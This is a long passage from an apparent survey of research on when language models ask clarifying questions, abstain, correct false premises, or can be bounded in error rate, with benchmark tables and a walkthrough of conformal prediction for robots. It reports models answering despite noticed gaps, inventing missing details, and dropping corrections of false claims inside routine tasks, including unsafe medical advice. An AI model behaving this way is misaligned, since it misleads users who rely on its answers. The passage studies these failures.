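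Most of these tests are based on the assumption that a good question narrows the request. Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025) point out in *Clarifying Ambiguities* that some requests are already too narrow. For example, someone who searches for "mirror effect in small room" may want general advice on decorating. The paper's method therefore has the model consider whether to broaden the request, narrow it or clarify what a word means before it writes a question.

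### What longer reasoning does

AbstentionBench suggests that models that reason before answering often detect gaps in a question but answer it anyway. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, including underspecified questions, questions with false premises and questions with unknown answers. A reply counts as abstention if it declines to answer, asks for information or points out the problem. The main score is the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

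Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Larger models did no better on average. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored about the same as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, even on mathematics and science. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

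The reasoning often mentioned doubts that the final answer left out, and sometimes the model made up the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent, but fail to flag the unsolvable ones. But models like s1.1, trained to second-guess themselves, also expressed doubts about answerable questions, so a doubt in the reasoning doesn't always mean the model has detected a real gap.

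Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards definite answers a program can check. In one family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage, abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. This fits the earlier argument about grading that favours guesses. Telling models in advance when they should abstain raised abstention without causing many more needless refusals.

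Step-by-step reasoning can help without that kind of training. In QuestBench, telling models to work step by step raised F1 for noticing incomplete equations from 65% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 30% to 84% for GPT-4o. The score fell from 22% to 12% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which was already trained to reason.

Step-by-step reasoning has a mixed effect on the choice of question. It raised Claude's score on the planning problems from 7.5% to 34.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24.5% to 16.4%. In the CLAIM experiments, Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. On all three test sets, R1 was better at asking about the right kind of missing information but worse at judging whether to ask. The gap in judgment was largest on ClariLM-test, where R1 was right 53.8% of the time and V3 77.8%.

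### Training models to ask

One way to train a model to ask clarifying questions is to reward each question according to the answer it later makes possible. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and the model can answer either correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and each question subtracts 0.1, then guessing scores 0.5 on average, while asking first scores 0.9. When the request is clear, answering immediately scores 1 and asking first still scores 0.9. The same reward therefore trains the model to ask when the request is ambiguous and answer immediately when it is clear, provided that someone, usually a simulated user, replies during training.

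Toles and colleagues used a simpler version that rewards a question for the reply it gets. They had Llama 3 8B write up to 40 questions for each incomplete problem, kept a question only if the informant replied with the deleted fact, and trained the model on the questions they kept. Recovery rose from 26.9% to 37.2% without any questions written by people. That is a relative gain of 38%, though the paper's abstract gives 27.6%. The trained model still did worse than GPT-4o.

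CLAIM decides when to ask by measuring disagreement among five models, as described earlier, and it uses the same measure to decide what to ask. For each unclear request in its training data, a language model writes three possible questions and simulates the user's reply to each. The five models then answer the request again with each reply. The best question is the one that reduces disagreement most:

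information gain = entropy before the reply − entropy after the reply

If the five models split three to two before any question, the entropy is 0.67. A question that brings them all into agreement reduces it by the full 0.67, while one that leaves a four-to-one split reduces it by only 0.17. On ClariLM-test, choosing questions this way raised the share that addressed the right missing information from 43.1% to 55.2% in a version of the model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. However, a question can bring all five models into agreement on a false answer.

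The finished model correctly judged whether to ask a clarifying question on 81.9% of ClariLM-test and 65.2% of CLAMBER, a broader test on which random guessing would score 50%. Yang and colleagues scored the model's decision and its question but not the answers that followed, so their results don't show whether the training reduced false answers.

*SpeakRL* (2025) rewards models for asking at the right time and about the right thing, and reports that they completed more tasks with shorter conversations. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to ask too few questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out what an ambiguous reference in a conversation meant, which took up to three questions. In one training run with GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, it stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it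 answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward was still 0.88, so the reward alone would have given little sign of the problem. In the other runs, the model kept asking.

### Needless questions and new subjects

Accuracy can hide needless questions when most of the requests in a test are incomplete. CLAIM's scores on IN3, a set of vague instructions for an assistant, are consistent with a test of 108 requests, 95 of them incomplete. If so, CLAIM missed 8 of the incomplete requests and asked needless questions on 6 of the 13 clear ones, so it made the right decision 94 times. A program that always asked would have been right 95 times. Thirteen clear requests are too few to estimate how often CLAIM would ask real users needless questions.

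*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. When prompted to decide whether to ask for clarification, GPT-5.6 Sol and other large models asked too often, while small Granite models asked too rarely. After extra training, a small Granite model balanced asking and answering better than the prompted models, even on subjects that weren't in its training data.

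Other results on new subjects are less encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained a model on IN3's training examples, and it correctly judged whether to ask a question in 89.8% of IN3 test cases but only 56.0% of CLAMBER cases. Training on CLAIM's more varied examples, without reinforcement learning, gave 85.2% on IN3 and 62.0% on CLAMBER. The variety seems to have helped the skill carry over, though 62.0% is still not much above chance.

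In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to ask for clarification on questions based on tables. It then did so on 5.6% of questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% from NQ Open, neither of which it had seen in training. When it had to answer directly, it did about as well as it had before learning to ask. This suggests that the training didn't weaken its knowledge or make it ask about everything. It may still have missed some gaps, since the rewriting study mentioned earlier roughly estimated that 15.9% of TriviaQA questions are underspecified.

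### False premises

A clear request can still rest on a false assumption. In an example from *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), someone finds a small bump under their armpit and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma, a cancer. Asking what the user means wouldn't help here, just as it wouldn't with the question about Freedonia's capital.

Stating an assumption can reinforce a user's mistake. If a user assumes from a bump that they have lymphoma, the reply "Assuming you have lymphoma, the main treatments are chemotherapy and radiation" may be true as a conditional statement, but it makes the mistake seem reasonable. The user needs to know that most such bumps have other causes.

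A model could instead ask for the evidence behind the premise, with a question such as "Has a doctor told you that this is lymphoma?" The answer would probably reveal that there is none. But a model will ask this only if it already suspects that the premise is false and is willing to mention the problem.

### Corrections that disappear inside a task

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found that models often correct a false claim when they see it alone but not when it is part of a routine task. They wrote 300 false premises and presented each one both ways. The task version added background, a description of the required output, and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. The last column shows how many of the corrections models made when they saw the claim alone were missing in the task version.

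| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected within a task | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

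These models clearly had the knowledge to make the corrections, so a test that presents false premises only in isolation would greatly overstate their reliability in ordinary work.

The rates probably overstate how often a model would fail to correct a single request. Each premise had up to ten task versions, and Chen and colleagues report how many attempts it took before a model complied, so one failure may have been enough to count. The prompts also included an instruction against extra comments, so a model that added no correction was doing what the user asked, although most users who want no commentary would presumably still want to know that their report contains a falsehood.

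Chen and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B to find out why the corrections disappeared. The false claim produced almost the same activity in both settings, and the model assigned its wording about the same probability. But when the claim appeared within a task, the early layers attended to it about 40% less, and activity in the middle layers shifted towards compliance. The later layers attended to it more, but apparently too late to change the reply.

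They conclude that the model registers the error but doesn't act on it. The similar internal activity is only weak evidence for this, because the same words would probably produce similar activity whether or not the model recognised them as false. The model also corrects the same claim when the claim is presented alone, which is better evidence.

They also calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity when it corrected a claim and when it complied, and added that difference to its activity as it wrote. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate from 0% to 58.2% without retraining. A model pushed towards correcting people might also dispute true statements, which a benchmark made up entirely of false premises can't detect.

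### Real health questions

Sambara and colleagues built MedRedFlag from 1,103 real questions on a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. In each case, the clinician had corrected a false assumption instead of answering the question as asked. Five models answered 100 of the questions. GPT-5 judged whether each reply addressed at least one false assumption, and whether it also gave the advice the user wanted as if the assumption were true. Its judgments matched those of physicians 93% of the time.

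The last three columns show how often models gave that advice with no special instructions, with an instruction to look for false assumptions first, and with a list of the assumptions the clinician had corrected.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Gave the advice | Told to look first | Given the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 55% | 33% |
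| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 52% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 67% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% | 56% | 49% |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61% of its replies. In an example that resembles the real cases, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warned her about infection and told her not to remove the splinter if the toe was red or swollen, then explained how to do it. The physicians thought she needed urgent care. They examined ten replies in which GPT-5 had made a correction, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

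Supplying the list helped every model, but even Claude Opus 4.5 gave the unwanted advice in a third of cases. Because the list leaves nothing for the model to detect, the remaining failures come from how it responds. Searching medical texts also reduced the unwanted advice, but made all five models less likely to address the false assumptions.

These figures measure unsafe advice more than hallucination. Instructions for removing a splinter can be accurate but unsafe for someone with diabetes. Sambara and colleagues also didn't test whether models wrongly challenge sound assumptions, so a model that doubted everything patients told it would do well on this benchmark despite being a poor source of medical advice. They also point out that the clinicians on the forum could be mistaken.

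### Whether better training would be enough

Much of the evidence supports the view that these failures reflect how developers train models, and that clarification itself works. The share of lost corrections ranged from 19% to 90% between models, so high rates aren't inevitable. Step-by-step instructions and changes to models' internal activity helped them notice and correct defects without adding any knowledge, and small models learned to ask better questions from a modest number of examples. The failures in MedRedFlag don't count against this view, because Sambara and colleagues changed only the prompts and the material the models saw.

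Trained systems are a fairer test, and their results are mixed. CLAIM scored 65.2% on CLAMBER, higher than any untrained model in the comparison, including some at least four times its size, but it still made the wrong decision about a third of the time. It is a small model trained on about 10,000 synthetic examples, so a larger one with more training could well do better. Some of its errors may also be reasonable disagreements, since people don't always agree on whether a request is clear. So far, the evidence supports the claim that models can be taught to ask, but not that current training teaches this reliably for every subject.

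This kind of training helps less when the model has learned the same falsehood the user believes. The models Chen and colleagues tested could correct most of the false premises because they already had the relevant knowledge.

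## What a guarantee would require

In the ClarifyGPT experiment, clarifying questions raised GPT-4's pass@1 on short Python tasks from 71% to 81%. That lowered the failure rate on those tasks, but it doesn't limit how often GPT-4 would fail on others. Limiting that would require a bound, which is a claim that the error rate will stay at or below some figure, such as 10%, as long as certain conditions hold. Ruling out error is stronger still, because it means no prompt leads to a false answer.

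The evidence in the previous sections shows only that error rates are lower with clarifying questions and stated assumptions. Guaranteeing a maximum error rate would require knowing every way a model can fail to give a true answer to an incomplete request.

### Five conditions for a true answer

Clarification leads reliably to a true answer only if all four steps described earlier succeed and the model knows the answer. The table shows which of these five conditions still matter when a model states an assumption instead of asking.

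| Condition | Asking a question | Stating an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model notices the gap | Needed | Needed |
| It asks the right question | Needed | Not needed |
| The user gives a true reply | Needed | Needed only if the assumption is wrong |
| The model uses the information | Needed | Needed, since the answer must follow from the assumption |
| The model knows the answer to the completed question | Needed | Needed |

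A model can still be right by luck when a condition fails, for example by guessing the intended championship, but a guarantee can't rely on luck. Even if each condition holds 95% of the time once the earlier ones have held, all five hold only 77% of the time. For all five to hold 95% of the time, each would have to hold about 99% of the time.

When a stated assumption is wrong, the user also has to notice the error. Fewer conditions apply if the aim is only to avoid misleading the user. For example, "If you mean the second division, the richest club is Leicester City" is true if the model noticed that the question didn't specify a division, answered under the assumption it stated, and knew the second division's finances.

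Neither clarification nor stating assumptions removes the first or last condition. Both also fail when the user believes a false premise that the model doesn't recognise as false, because an honest user will confirm it.

### The most that asking could achieve

A simple formula shows how much the last condition matters. Let r be the share of underspecified prompts for which the first four conditions hold, so that the model ends up with a complete question. The overall error rate is then:

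error = (1 − r) × error when guessing + r × error when fully specified

In the paired study by Sadi and colleagues, the five open-weight models got 52.0% of their attempted answers wrong when the subject was missing and 39.1% wrong when it was present.

| Share resolved (r) | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% |
| 0.337 | 47.7% |
| 0.8 | 41.7% |
| 1 | 39.1% |

The second row uses the share of incomplete prompts on which the models asked for the subject or declined to answer, and assumes that a user then resolved all of those prompts. A company could not reach a 10% error rate with these models, even if every incomplete prompt were resolved.

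Nobody measured these combined rates. The formula assumes that the prompts a model resolves are about as hard as average, but the study's totals suggest that they were harder. The models got about 46% of the complete versions wrong where they had asked or declined without the subject, compared with about 36% where they had guessed. Using 46% instead of 39.1% for the resolved prompts raises the estimate in the second row to about 50%, so asking would have gained only two points.

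The 14 exam questions with missing answer options may explain part of that difference. The prompts also varied in how much they left out, and some incomplete versions still narrowed the answer considerably, so the rates would not apply to a different set of questions.

### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

If no model could ever be free of false answers, there would be no point in trying to rule them out. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offer a proof of this, which rests on a simplified world with three main assumptions:

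- A language model is a computable function. It takes any string of text and always returns another string after a finite amount of work.
- The truth is also a computable function, f, which gives exactly one correct output for every string.
- A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f for at least one string.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of every model and a list of every prompt. The table shows the first three models' yes-or-no answers to the first three prompts.

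| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The last row contains the reverse of each answer on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong about prompt 1, model 2 about prompt 2, and so on. The full list is infinite and has a separate row for each stage of each model's training, so further training doesn't help. The truth in the last row is still computable, because a program can run each model and return a different answer.

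In a second version, the correct answer to each prompt differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. This requires more than two possible answers. Model 3, for example, is then wrong about prompt 3 and every later prompt, so it makes infinitely many errors.

The proof fixes the models first and then picks a truth that contradicts them. For example, a model that answers "yes" to everything makes no errors in a world where "yes" is always correct, and the proof shows only that it makes errors in some other world. So no model can be right in every possible world, but the proof does not show which errors a given model makes in ours, or how many.

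Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable for real models too. That conclusion is best supported for a model that has to answer any question, since some questions require more computation than a model can do. One of their examples is listing every string of a given length made from two letters. There are over a billion such strings of length 30, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so every existing model will fail at some length.

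Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can solve this problem in general. If a model that always answers "yes" or "no" made only finitely many mistakes on it, someone could store the corrections in a table and consult the table before asking the model. Together, the table and the model would solve the problem for every program, which Turing's proof rules out, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

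Even if a model must make infinitely many mistakes, they may still be rare in practice, because people ask only a small part of all possible questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply to proofs that hallucination is inevitable, makes this claim in its title. For most users, a bound on how often the model is wrong about the questions they ask would matter more than a proof about all possible questions.

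The proof also has little to do with clarification. In its simplified world, every prompt has exactly one correct output, so all the errors it predicts are on complete questions, where there is nothing to ask the user.

### What abstaining costs

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which conflicts with the proof less than it seems to. Taken literally, the proof's definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives some other answer. But Xu and colleagues accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that sometimes answers questions from outside its training data will still be wrong in some possible world, however many other questions it declines.

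A model can therefore avoid all false answers by withholding answers, and how many true answers it loses depends on how well it can tell which of its answers are true. Kalai and colleagues give the full SimpleQA results for the two OpenAI models compared earlier. The last column, selective risk, is calculated from the others.

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
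| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

The GPT-5 model lost very little accuracy by abstaining, which suggests that it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Yet more than half of the answers it did give were false. To avoid giving any false answers, it would have to abstain on at least 78% of the questions, and 78% would be enough only if it could perfectly distinguish its true answers from its false ones. If it couldn't distinguish them at all, it would have to abstain on every question.

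Telling a model that it may abstain doesn't ensure that it will. In another test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Abstaining correctly can be easier for a model with less knowledge. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to judge its confidence each time. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

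A clarifying question can recover an answer that abstaining would give up, but only when the user has the missing information.

### A robot that asks when it is unsure

Some systems come with a guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person what to do. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options and bounds how often the set leaves out the right one.

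In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model picks a letter, and the probability it gives to each letter is used as the confidence in that option.

These confidences may be badly wrong, so the researchers first collect N calibration cases, which are situations where they know the right option. The score for each case is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at this position, rounded up:

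position = (N + 1) × (1 − target error rate)

With 100 calibration cases and a target of 10%, the result is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.80. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a model confidence of at least 0.20. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person wants. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90, the robot keeps only that option and goes ahead without asking.

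The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 100 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st smallest calibration score is therefore at least 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest would give 89.1%, just short of the target. When the new score is within the threshold, the right option is among the survivors. If it is the only survivor, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, a person who answers correctly will choose it.

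This argument doesn't require a good model. A worse model assigns less confidence to the right option, which moves the threshold and lets more options pass, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85%, PaLM 2, a Google model, led to a correct plan 87% of the time and needed help in 67% of cases. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, also reached 87% but needed help in 86% of cases.

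Ren and colleagues extended the method to whole sequences of steps by scoring each sequence on its worst step. They tested this on a longer task, in which a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it couldn't ask for help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

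### When the bound fails

The 90% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected, so the success rate with any one set may be lower. With 100 cases, about one set in a hundred would give a true success rate below roughly 82%. Ren and colleagues allow for this by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling 400 cases took them 1.5 to 4 hours.

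The bound is also an average over situations. A robot with a 10% error rate could make all its errors with metal bowls and still meet the target. For the same reason, the bound doesn't limit selective risk. Suppose that one option survives in 50 of 100 situations, several survive in the other 50, and the right option is missing in 10 of the 100. If those 10 are all situations where only one option survives, the robot is wrong 20% of the time when it acts without asking.

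Several changes can break the guarantee altogether:

- **Changed conditions.** The argument about ranks fails if the new situations differ from the calibration cases, for example because the robot moves to another kitchen or its users phrase their instructions differently.
- **Wrong replies.** The proof assumes that people answer faithfully. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and one reply in ten is wrong, the success rate can fall by up to 6.7 points.
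- **No correct option.** When all four listed steps are wrong, the right choice is E, and the person can supply the missing step. This works only if E survives the threshold and the person knows what the step should be.
- **Failures after the plan.** In the kitchen task, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans and that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly.

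The third of these matters most for factual questions. A person knows which bowl they meant, so if the right option is in the set, the model can ask and then act correctly. But someone who asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature can't tell the model whether it was Jon Fosse or Haruki Murakami. Conformal prediction could still bound how often a set of candidate answers leaves out the true one, given enough questions with known answers to calibrate it. However, "either Fosse or Murakami" doesn't answer the question, so the model would have to look up the winner or abstain.

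### Checking sources and running tests

Clarification deals with the request, but a system can also check the output, for example by comparing a claim with a source or running a program on test inputs. These checks can catch errors on complete questions, including those that would remain if r were 1.

Suppose a hypothetical check catches 90% of false answers and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If the models in the paired study answered 100 complete questions, about 39 answers would be false. The check would let through about 4 false answers and 58 true ones, for a selective risk of about 6%. It would also hold back about 38 answers, and unless the model can find better ones, those questions would go unanswered, just as if the model had abstained.

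The proof that hallucination is inevitable implies that a model can't rid itself of hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues point out that adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem applies to that model too. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem no longer applies once a system uses tools or outside knowledge, such as a database. They consider this a potentially effective remedy but leave open whether it works at scale. They also argue that language models shouldn't make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids or human control.

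Checking a claim against a source shows at most that the source supports it, and the source may be wrong. Many claims may have no source at all. The check can also go wrong, since a language model often does it. Mohsin and colleagues list further weaknesses in systems that retrieve documents: only a limited amount of text fits in the prompt, the search may rank irrelevant passages highly, and the model may write something only loosely connected to what it retrieved.

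Source checking also misses interpretation errors, such as DR Tulu's report on bleeding from the lungs in reply to a question about tonsil surgery.

Program tests are stricter because the computer compares actual outputs with expected ones. Tests can rule out error when a function accepts few enough inputs to try them all, such as the 256 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most programs accept far too many inputs for that, so tests can only support an upper limit on how often they fail. If a program passes 300 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use, one can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of those inputs. With the 33 tests in the specification study, the figure would be about 9%.

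Like conformal prediction, that bound depends on future cases resembling the ones already tried. Programmers usually choose their test inputs by hand, so the calculation rarely applies exactly. The bound also fails if the model revises its program until the tests pass, because the program may then fit the tests better than it fits other inputs. And testing can't always establish whether a program will stop, since one that has run for an hour might finish a minute later or never.

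A mathematical proof can cover every input, but like a test, it only compares the program with a specification that somebody wrote. In the earlier example of sorting customers by name, a program could pass every test and still sort by a different name from the one the user meant. A clarifying question can help where none of these checks can, particularly if it asks for an example. A user who shows how three customers should be sorted tells the model which name to sort by and gives it a test to run.
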